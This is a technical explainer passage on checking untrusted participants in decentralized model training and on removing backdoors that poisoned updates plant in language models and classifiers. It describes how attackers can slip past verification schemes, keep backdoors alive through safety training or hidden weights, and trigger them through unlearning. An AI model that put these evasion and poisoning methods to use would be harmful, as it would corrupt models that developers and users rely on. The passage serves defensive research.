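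Rounding also complicates recomputation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, so two honest trainers can end up with slightly different weights. A verifier that allows for these differences must accept a margin of error, and an attacker may be able to hide a change within it.

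### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, gives the same job to two or more trainers and investigates only if their results differ. A referee with little computing power can then find out who is wrong, because the trainers started from the same weights and must have diverged somewhere.

Suppose two trainers disagree after 8,000 steps, and the first difference arose in step 5,003. Each has saved the model every 400 steps and sends the referee a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if any weight does. The hashes match at step 4,800 and differ at 5,200. The trainers rerun that stretch and save every 20 steps, which narrows the dispute to steps 5,000 to 5,020. A third pass over those 20 steps finds step 5,003. The reruns add less than 6% to each trainer's work.

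One step of training a large model is still too much for the referee, so the trainers next list the operations within it, such as matrix multiplications, with hashes of what went into each and what came out. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ:

- If the trainers name different operations, the referee checks the model's published structure.
- If they claim different inputs, the referee traces the input to the agreed weights or data, or to an earlier operation on which both agreed.
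- If they claim different outputs from the same input, the referee performs that one operation.

The last case takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Verde also detects a trainer who adds poisoned examples, because the client sets the training data in advance and the referee can look it up.

The guarantee requires at least one honest trainer for every job. If all the trainers on a job collude and send the same poisoned result, no dispute arises. If they are all dishonest but send different results, the referee still accepts a wrong one. Every job also has to run at least twice, which in a network like Covenant's would at least halve the useful work.

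Verde also requires honest trainers to get bit-for-bit identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. On a data-center GPU, it increased training time by 67% for a language model with one billion weights and adapter fine-tuning time by 126% for one with eight billion. The 2025 version worked only at a higher numerical precision than large-scale training normally uses. It also supported only one GPU per trainer, while each participant in Covenant-72B split the model over at least eight. Gensyn has since extended the library to several GPUs and to models of up to 72 billion weights, but only for running models, not training them. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes using Verde to settle disputes over how a language model graded answers.

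### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

INTELLECT-2 used a check called TOPLOC, which needs less computation and also tolerates differences between GPUs. An untrusted machine records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens as it generates an answer. A trusted validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Recording the fingerprints slowed the untrusted machines by only about 1%.

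TOPLOC reliably detects a machine that runs a smaller, compressed or altered model. But the fingerprints show only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote the text. A machine could take an answer from anywhere, feed it through the right model and submit valid fingerprints. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added several checks:

- The validator looks at how likely the correct model was to choose each token. If another model wrote the text, too many of the tokens are improbable.
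- An answer must end at the maximum length or with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%, so that a machine can't save work by stopping early.
- A formula based on the machine's address and the training step determines which questions it gets, so it can't pick easy ones.
- The rewards that the machine reports must lie within set limits.

An attacker can still insert text that the correct model could plausibly have written. When Blagoev and colleagues tested a similar check on token probabilities, it caught only about 20% of the answers containing "2 + 2 = 5". A machine could also write many honest answers to its assigned questions and submit only those with a trait it wants to spread. To prevent this, the organizers would have to fix the random numbers behind every token and make the results exactly reproducible. A limit on rewards alone also can't catch a wrong answer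 that the machine reports as correct.

### Scoring an update by how much it helps

Templar's system, Gauntlet, doesn't try to establish how a participant produced an update. A validator applies a scaled-down copy of the update to the model and measures the change in its loss on some text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) define the score in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* as

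score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where L is the loss, Δ the update and β a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the score is 0.004. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank participants, much as chess ratings rank players by their results against one another.

A participant could get a good score by copying somebody else's update. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text in every round and scores the update twice, once on that text and once on randomly chosen text. An update usually helps most on the text used to train it. If the score is higher on the assigned text, such as 0.006 against 0.004, the participant receives +1, and if it is lower, −1. The running average of these marks stays above zero for a participant who trains on the assigned text and near zero for one who copies. Gauntlet multiplies the participant's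 rating by this average, so copying earns almost nothing.

Participants must also send their updates on time, in the right format, and from a model that matches the validator's. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so four in a row leave only 32% of it. The validator then averages the updates of the top participants, 15 in Templar's first run and up to 20 for Covenant-72B. Before averaging, it evens out the updates' sizes, which blocks the kind of scaling attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used.

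These tests remove updates that damage the model in general, but a backdoor barely affects the loss on ordinary text. An attacker can train honestly on the assigned text, add some poisoned documents, and send an update that lowers the loss on both samples. Gauntlet permits the extra documents because it rewards participants for using more data than the organizers asked for. High scores would then keep the attacker among the top participants, with about a fifteenth of the weight each round. Good benchmark results such as Covenant-72B's don't rule out such an attack.

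Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that malicious participants may go undetected, and that one bad update can do harm before the ratings reflect it. In the first run, the validators could score only five participants per round, but they averaged updates from three times as many.

### Taking turns and checking a tenth of the steps

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) combines occasional checks with the tendency of honest training to overwrite a backdoor. At every step, the model's owner randomly picks one trainer, who updates the model on a batch of data and returns it.

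In their theory, an attacker needs τ bad turns to install a backdoor, and p is the chance that the next turn goes to a malicious trainer. With p = 0.1 and τ = 3, the average time to install it depends on what honest steps do to a half-finished backdoor:

- If honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, each bad turn takes 1/0.1 = 10 steps to come up, and three take 30.
- If a single honest step erases all progress, the attacker needs three bad turns in a row. One bad turn takes 10 steps on average, two in a row take (10 + 1) × 10 = 110, and three in a row take (110 + 1) × 10 = 1,110.

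The general formulas are τ/p and (1 − p^τ)/(q × p^τ), where q = 1 − p. Real training should fall between the two cases.

A finished backdoor survives up to π honest steps in a row, and one more removes it. If π is 5 and each step has a p = 0.1 chance of being malicious, removal takes 8.8 steps on average. The theory assumes that a backdoor that has just faded needs only one malicious step to work again. If honest steps don't erase the attacker's progress, the attacker restores the backdoor after another 10 steps on average, so it works 8.8/(8.8 + 10) = 47% of the time. If honest steps do erase progress, restoring it takes 1,000 steps on average, and the backdoor works less than 1% of the time.

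The owner also checks 10% of the steps and rejects any bad update it finds. A checker that recognizes 90% of bad updates therefore blocks only 9% of them, which raises the two installation times from 30 to 33 steps and from 1,110 to about 1,460. The defense depends mainly on the penalty, which cuts a trainer's chance of being picked by a fifth each time the owner catches it. Seddik and colleagues prove that if training goes on forever, malicious trainers' share of the turns falls to zero.

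One test of the defense used a small image classifier with 100 trainers, half of them malicious. The attackers put a 3×3-pixel patch on 30% of the images in their batches. After 10,000 steps, the backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time without checks and 7.2% with them, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 80%. The checks added less than 3% to the computing time. In a shorter test of 1,000 steps with half the trainers malicious, however, the backdoor stayed close to its maximum success rate despite the checks.

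The result after 10,000 steps is hard to reconcile with the penalty as the paper states it. Even if the attackers kept getting half the turns, the owner would catch about 450 bad updates, or nine for each of the 50 malicious trainers. Each catch cuts a trainer's weight by a fifth, so nine would leave 13% of the original weight, and the attackers would still get about 12% of the turns. Seddik and colleagues estimate that this backdoor needs two bad turns and survives 27 honest ones. By their formulas, it would still work about 70% of the time with the attackers at 12% of the turns, even if honest steps erased unfinished progress. The faster collapse would make sense if catching one malicious trainer penalized them all, but a real owner would have to know who they all were already to impose that penalty.

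### Whether the assumptions hold

The defense assumes that attackers don't know when training will end. An attacker who did could wait and poison the last few steps, leaving no honest steps afterward to remove the backdoor. Keeping this secret is difficult because trainers need to know the learning rate, which organizers normally lower toward the end. For Covenant-72B, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak before a short final phase on better data. The owner could instead run the last steps on a trusted machine. If the backdoor survives 27 honest steps, 28 would be enough in theory. This wouldn't protect anyone who used an intermediate version of the model, such as those Covenant AI published.

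The backdoor also has to fade under honest training. The patch backdoor in the experiment did, but other attackers have hidden backdoors in weights that honest training rarely changes, and π could be very large for those backdoors.

The researchers simulated the checker instead of running a real one. Using figures from their earlier verification method, they had it recognize 90% of bad updates and never accuse an honest trainer. False accusations would reduce honest trainers' share of the turns as well.

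The assumption that trainers take turns may be the hardest to carry over to large models. One hundred trainers who take turns work no faster than one, so the large open training runs average many updates at once. The formulas don't cover averaging, which weakens each bad update but also interrupts the sequences of honest steps that the defense relies on. If 10% of participants are malicious and 17 contribute to each round, only about 17% of rounds contain no bad update.

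Turn-taking is also vulnerable because nothing dilutes the model a trainer hands back. The theory assumes that attackers can poison their data but cannot change the weights directly. An attacker who could install a backdoor in one turn would need only 10 steps on average at p = 0.1, whether or not honest steps erase partial progress.

### Deposits and penalties

Some networks make participants put down money that they lose if a check catches them. Suppose that cheating on one step gains a trainer g and that the chance of being caught is c. Cheating doesn't pay if

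deposit > g × (1 − c)/c

With Seddik and colleagues' figures, c is 9%, so the deposit has to be about ten times the gain. If a trainer could save one dollar by skipping a step, a deposit of just over ten dollars would remove the incentive to skip it. This is why deposits work well against laziness and why random checks can be enough to keep paid workers honest.

An attacker's gain may come from outside the network. If a backdoor is worth a million dollars and takes three bad steps, and the attacker escapes all the checks 75% of the time, the deposit would have to exceed three million dollars to deter the attack. A deposit that large would also exclude nearly every honest volunteer. If the check can't detect backdoors, as with loss scores, the chance of catching the attacker is close to zero and no deposit is large enough. The attacker may even earn rewards for the poisoned updates.

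Payments can discourage one participant from posing as several. Gauntlet does this by squaring participants' scores before dividing the rewards. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, ten GPUs would earn 10² = 100 shares as one participant, but only ten shares in total as ten separate participants. Squaring the scores doesn't stop an attacker who cares more about influence than income, since each participant in the top group has the same weight in the average.

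Penalties also put honest participants at risk. A worker in INTELLECT-2 could be penalized if a faulty download gave it the wrong weights, so each worker compared a hash of the downloaded model with a published value before starting.

### What a ledger records

Open networks often keep records on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. INTELLECT-2's ledger recorded each worker's registration and contributions, tied to a cryptographic key. Participants in Templar's network uploaded their updates to cloud storage and posted the access details on the Bittensor blockchain. Records like these can show which key sent an update and when, and they prevent the sender from later denying or replacing it.

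A poisoned update can pass a signature check just as a clean one can. The check confirms that the file hasn't changed since the sender signed it, but doesn't cover the data or calculations used to produce it. The signer may be an honest participant who trained on a poisoned web page. If the signer is an attacker, the organizers can exclude that key, but in a network open to anyone the attacker can register another.

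Someone also has to decide which entries earn rewards and which updates go into the model. In Templar's first run, the validator with the largest deposit chose the list of top participants and supplied the official copy of the model, so a dishonest validator could have favored poisoned updates. Control of the ledger can also be disputed. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network and cutting off payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. Covenant AI said it would continue training elsewhere.

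## Removing poison that has already spread

Evicting an attacker stops new poison from entering a network, but it doesn't clean the honest nodes that have already averaged the attacker's model into their own. In the earlier line A–B–C–D, with A as the attacker, suppose B cuts its link to A after three rounds and honest training removes none of the backdoor. B, C and D then hold the backdoor at strengths of 0.52, 0.19 and 0.04. They keep averaging with one another until all three settle at 0.25, so D ends up more than six times as poisoned as it was when B cut the link. Even if honest training removes 20% of the backdoor per round, D's level triples from 0.02 to 0.06 before falling.

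Deleting the poisoned examples doesn't undo the changes they have already made to the model's weights. Subtracting the attacker's updates from the final model doesn't fully undo them either. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) explain in *Federated Unlearning* that every round starts from a model that contains all the nodes' earlier contributions, so after the first round even the honest nodes' updates depend on the poison. The subtraction would therefore not give the model that the honest nodes would have trained without the attacker.

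Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Researchers developed many of its methods to comply with privacy laws that let people withdraw their data, and these methods don't always remove poison.

### How long backdoors last after the attackers leave

The repair that takes the least extra work is to remove the attackers and wait for training by the honest participants to overwrite the backdoor. Reducing the backdoor to 1% of its original strength takes about 21 rounds if each round removes 20% of what remains, but about 4,600 if each round removes 0.1%.

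*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a language model trained across a network in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers. The attacker controlled one group of middle layers and did not have the whole model or the dataset. Adding a trigger word cut the share of aligned responses from 80% to 6%. After further safety training on the finished model, the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases.

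*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a backdoor's trigger no longer made a difference after preference training on clean data. The backdoor had made models such as Llama 3 8B comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Before the clean training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 of 4,500) gave a success rate above 90%.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo. They had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, and 50 to 100 examples of safe behavior greatly weakened it but did not eliminate it. They note that such fine-tuning probably changes only a small number of weights, as LoRA does. If that is why the backdoor was easy to weaken, networks that exchange adapters may be easier to repair than networks that train whole models.

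Safety training may work best on backdoors that affect the behavior it covers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on backdoors, describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. Attacks that made the model useless on command, changed its beliefs, or made it reveal its prompt measurably survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Attacks that made it comply with harmful requests, which safety training directly opposes, survived less well. Ersoy and colleagues' result doesn't fit this pattern, since their backdoor also targeted safe behavior.

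In federated learning, some backdoors last for hundreds of rounds. *BackFed* (2025) tested text models with 10% of nodes malicious. The attackers used model replacement for 200 rounds, and the backdoor still succeeded more than 95% of the time 200 rounds after they stopped. *SPA* (2025) introduces an attack whose success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attackers stopped, while most older attacks faded quickly. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), attackers took part in the first 400 rounds of training an image classifier protected by FLAME. Their backdoor held steady for over 1,000 rounds. The last two results come from the attacks' inventors, who had an incentive to pick settings in which their attacks last.

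How long a backdoor lasts depends partly on where it sits in the model. *ATAAT* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, describes placing it in weights that are nearly inactive in ordinary use. Clean training barely changes those weights, so it doesn't overwrite the backdoor. This isn't always enough, because Neurotoxin, an older attack built on a similar idea, faded gradually in the 1,000-round test. *SPA* instead makes the model represent triggered inputs much like genuine members of the target category, so honest updates are less likely to weaken the backdoor.

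Defenders who wait for the poison to fade also find it hard to predict how long that will take. *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that persistence was non-linear and depended on thresholds, so a defender can't calculate when the model will be safe by measuring the decay over a few rounds.

### Going back or starting again

A server can return to a copy of the model that it saved before the attack, which contains no trace of the backdoor. This requires storage for the saved copies and throws away all later training. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also points out that the server doesn't know when the attack began.

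Testing saved copies of the model may not reveal the poison. In the CHORUS experiments, the backdoor had almost no visible effect for the first half of training, so a copy from that period would have passed a test for refusals while still carrying some of the poison. If the attacker took part from the beginning, only the initial model is safe. Restarting from it discards less work in fine-tuning, where the initial model is already a finished language model and the network loses only its adapters.

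Researchers judge other repairs against retraining without the bad nodes. The server doesn't need any history for this, but the remaining nodes have to repeat all their work. *Potion* (2024) explains that retraining brings the backdoor back if any poisoned examples remain in the data, even though privacy researchers treat retraining as perfect unlearning.

Sometimes no node is malicious, as when Zhao and colleagues scattered poisoned examples across honest nodes' data. Excluding every affected node could then mean excluding the whole network, so the nodes would have to find and remove the poisoned examples before retraining.

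### Rebuilding a model from stored updates

FedEraser, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, shortens retraining by reusing old updates. During normal training, the server keeps every node's update from, for example, every second round. To remove a bad node, it returns to the initial model and goes through the saved rounds in order:

1. Each remaining node briefly trains the current repaired model, with about half the usual number of passes over its data.
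2. The server combines the direction of this new update with the length of the old one. If the old update was (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the new one is (0.8, 0.6), which has a length of 1, the result is (4, 3).
3. The server averages the results and adds the average to the repaired model.

Half the rounds with half the training in each should take a quarter of the time.

FedRecover asks less of the nodes and more of the server, which keeps every update and every version of the shared model. The server replays the training from the initial model and estimates what each honest node would have sent:

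estimated update = old update + H × (repaired model − old model)

The updates are gradients, and H measures how quickly a node's gradient changes as the weights change. The server estimates H from a few exact updates. Suppose the model has only one weight. In some round of the original training, the weight was 5 and a node reported a gradient of 4. If the repaired model's weight is 4 in the same round and H is 2, the estimated gradient is 4 + 2 × (4 − 5) = 2.

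Errors in these estimates would build up, so the nodes compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. They also compute an exact update whenever an estimate is suspiciously large. Not counting those additional updates, a run of 2,000 rounds needs 222 exact updates from each node, which saves 89% of the work.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on handwritten digits with 100 nodes, 40 of them malicious. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 1%, as it did with retraining, but the nodes did 88% less work. When the server replayed the honest nodes' old updates without adjusting them, the model did little better than guessing, so the old updates were evidently useful only as a starting point for estimates.

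The experiments needed up to 200 gigabytes of storage. Cao and colleagues estimate 100 terabytes for a million phones that each take part in 100 rounds, even with a small image classifier. Storage is a minor problem for a small group, because sixteen nodes that exchange 80-megabyte adapters for 24 rounds produce about 31 gigabytes of updates.

The greater obstacle is that both methods require trusting a server that sees and keeps each node's updates, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Anyone who later breaks into the server also gets the whole history of updates. The server also needs a list of the bad nodes. In tests with an untargeted attack, FedRecover usually matched retraining even when the list was incomplete. But the missed attackers also took part in the retraining, so matching it doesn't prove that the model was clean.

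*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that starts from the poisoned model instead of the initial one. It needs only the bad nodes' last ten updates and a small clean dataset. The server averages the updates, adjusts the average so that it would harm the model's performance on the clean data as much as possible, and subtracts the result from the model. The server repeats this for ten rounds while the remaining nodes train as usual, then runs 40 ordinary training rounds.

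The table shows their comparison on handwritten digits, with 20 nodes, six of them malicious. Before the repair, the backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time and accuracy was 97.8%.

| Method | What the server must have | Attack success after repair | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | List of bad nodes | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |
| FedEraser | The list and all nodes' updates at intervals | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
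| FedRecover | The list, all nodes' updates and all shared models | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 |
| FAUN | The list, bad nodes' last ten updates and clean data | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |

All four methods nearly eliminated the backdoor, so they differ mainly in accuracy and speed. FedEraser and FedRecover took longer than retraining, although both are meant to save effort. The comparison ran both for the full 200 rounds, so FedEraser couldn't save time by skipping any. FedRecover shifts work from the nodes to the server, which a total in seconds doesn't show.

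FAUN may not work quite as its inventors describe. In their equations, each subtraction moves the model toward the point, within a set distance, where its error on clean data is highest, so some of the effect may come from damaging the model overall and letting honest nodes rebuild it. FAUN also worked on color photographs, where it left the backdoor at 1.3%, compared with 0.2% after retraining.

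### Fine-tuning and pruning

A server with clean examples can fine-tune the poisoned model on them without needing a training history or a list of bad nodes. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean images of handwritten digits to match FedRecover. The repaired model was much less accurate when the mix of digits in those images differed from the mix in the nodes' data. A hospital network would therefore need a clean dataset that is representative of its hospitals' data, as it would for FLTrust.

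Each node can also fine-tune the final model on its own clean data. This is useful if the server is the attacker, as in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), where the server planted a backdoor that made a language model insert advertisements into its answers. A few steps of training on a node's own questions and answers gradually suppressed the backdoor.

Pruning sets selected weights to zero, and honest training then restores the lost accuracy. In *FedUP* (2025), this took far fewer rounds than retraining, though it usually took more rounds when the nodes' data differed. In principle, pruning could remove a backdoor from nearly inactive weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. But the defender would have to choose the right weights, and an attacker could instead put the backdoor in weights that the model needs for its ordinary task.

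### Repair without a server

A peer-to-peer network has no central training history to replay. Each node has received only its neighbors' models, and by the time anyone notices a backdoor, the network may have averaged the poison into every model many times. The nodes could all restore their own saved copies, but they would first have to agree on which round to return to.

They would also have to act together. Suppose A has left the line, honest training doesn't weaken the backdoor, and B, C and D all hold it at full strength. If only D cleans its model, C reinfects it in the next round, and the backdoor eventually settles at 0.67 in all three models. If C and D both clean theirs, it settles at 0.33. The backdoor disappears only if all three clean their models in the same round or stop averaging until everyone has finished.

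Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, coordinate the repair by sending one correction to every node. Their goal is a repaired network that is hard to distinguish from a retrained one. For any set of possible results,

P(repaired models are in the set) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained models are in the set) + δ

and the same must hold with the two swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart.

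The method relies on the fact that, with symmetric weights, an old contribution eventually has an equal weight of 1/N in each of the N models. A node that deletes some of its examples first calculates

correction = H⁻¹ × (sum of the gradients on the deleted examples) / (number of examples kept)

where H describes how the error curves around the current weights. This estimates how the node's own model would change without those examples. The node adds random noise and sends the correction to its neighbors, who pass it on. Every node adds 1/N of the correction to its model, and one more round of training restores accuracy.

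With an approximation of H, the method needs only about as much storage as the model itself. An earlier method, PDUDT, stores a history that grows with the number of rounds and neighbors, and needs up to 200 further rounds of training. In tests with ten nodes, the new method took up to 97% less time than retraining. On color photographs, with the nodes connected in a ring, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 59.0% after retraining, and the gap was larger when the nodes' data differed. The guarantee covers convex problems but not deep networks, and the researchers didn't test the method on backdoors.

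The method has two weaknesses when used to remove poison. First, the node with the bad examples has to calculate the correction. This works for an honest hospital that discovers false records in its own data, but an attacker could refuse, or send a "correction" that harms every model in the network. Second, the method assumes that the poison has spread equally, which isn't always true. In the line of four with 20% decay, B holds four times as much of the backdoor as D, so a correction large enough for B would be too large for D.

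Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) tested backdoor removal in *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning*. In their system, a single model moves at random from node to node. The node with the poisoned examples trains the model to raise its error on them and adds noise, while the other nodes train it normally. With ten nodes, the backdoor's success rate fell within 100 steps from over 90% to about 10%, the rate expected by chance.

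Ordinary fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor as well as the new method did. In the paper's main comparison, fine-tuning left the backdoor at about 18% on digits and 25% to 30% on color photographs. But in a separate test without the noise, fine-tuning reached 10.3% and 10.9%, and the new method 10.3% and 11.2%. Lamri and Maniatakos say their method reaches these levels in fewer steps. It also needs the node with the poison to cooperate. Because there is only one model, no carriers can reinfect it, but they could in a network where each node keeps its own model.

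Exact removal is possible in theory. *A Unified Framework for Training-Dataset Aggregation and Exact Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a peer-to-peer protocol that produces a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. The distribution is the same one that pooling all the data in one place would produce, and the nodes can remove any participant's dataset from it exactly. Ordinary neural-network training doesn't produce such a distribution.

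Biswas and colleagues suggest that once several neighbors have confirmed a trigger found by ARGUS, they could use it to remove the backdoor from a model instead of rejecting the model. For example, a node might add the trigger to its own correctly labeled images and train the model on them. Other researchers have removed backdoors this way from single models and in networks with a server, but Biswas and colleagues leave the peer-to-peer version for future work.

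### Tracing the source

Most repairs start from a list of bad nodes, and a network that misses one will soon be poisoned again. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a system for finding bad nodes when the model is already in use. It starts from one input that the model misclassified because of the attack and traces the error back to the nodes that caused it. It worked on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it. However, someone has to notice a misclassified input first, which may never happen with a well-hidden backdoor.

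In a peer-to-peer network, tracing can lead to an innocent carrier, such as C in the line of four. *DICE* (2025) explains that data's influence passes from node to node during training, and that methods that measure only the data's effect after training miss this spread.

Dated copies of the models would help trace the backdoor to its source. In the example, the backdoor reached B in the first round, C in the second and D in the third, which suggests that it came from A. However, the first traces are weak and easy to miss, and an attacker could falsify its own records unless the network logs signed updates as they arrive.

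The network could also have a suspect node train alone, starting from a clean model. A carrier's own data wouldn't recreate the backdoor, but a poisoned dataset probably would. This would identify an honest node with poisoned data, but not an attacker who behaves well during the test.

Blaming the wrong node does harm even if the repair succeeds. In Malkani's experiments with medical centers, losing the largest center's honest data lowered accuracy more than most of the attacks did under the same rules. If the real source stays in the network, the repaired models will also absorb the backdoor again.

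### Testing whether a repair worked

A model can have a low attack success rate without having recovered, because it may have replaced the attacker's answer with a different wrong one. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) therefore also measures how often the model gives triggered inputs their true label again. *Potion* calls this return to the true label "healing" and suggests that most unlearning methods would fail to achieve it.

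Both measurements require knowing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it could plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and check whether the repair removes it. Many unlearning studies use this kind of test, but *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) found that models quickly forget planted backdoors during ordinary fine-tuning, because the backdoor has little to do with the rest of the data. A repair can therefore pass the test even if it does no more than ordinary fine-tuning. It may also remove the test backdoor but leave one that an attacker designed to persist.

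Passing a privacy test doesn't show that the poison's effects are gone either. After Wu, Tao and colleagues applied their repair, an outsider trying to tell which examples had been in the training data did little better than guessing. But a model can lose the traces of individual examples and keep the behavior it learned from them. *Position* (2026) summarizes experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the poison's effects, although they were given exactly the poisoned examples to forget.

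Some repairs may hide a backdoor instead of removing it. According to the TrojAI report, adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model against it, sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely. Those models then behaved well in tests with other inputs, but the backdoor still worked with the real trigger. A search for approximate triggers would be less likely to find such a backdoor than before the repair.

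Unlearning can activate a backdoor. In *BadFU* (2025), the attacker trains on poisoned examples together with camouflage examples that cancel their effect, then later asks the server to unlearn the camouflage. In one test on color photographs, the backdoor succeeded 14.7% of the time before unlearning and 85.6% afterward. A server that tests its model only before removing data would miss this attack.
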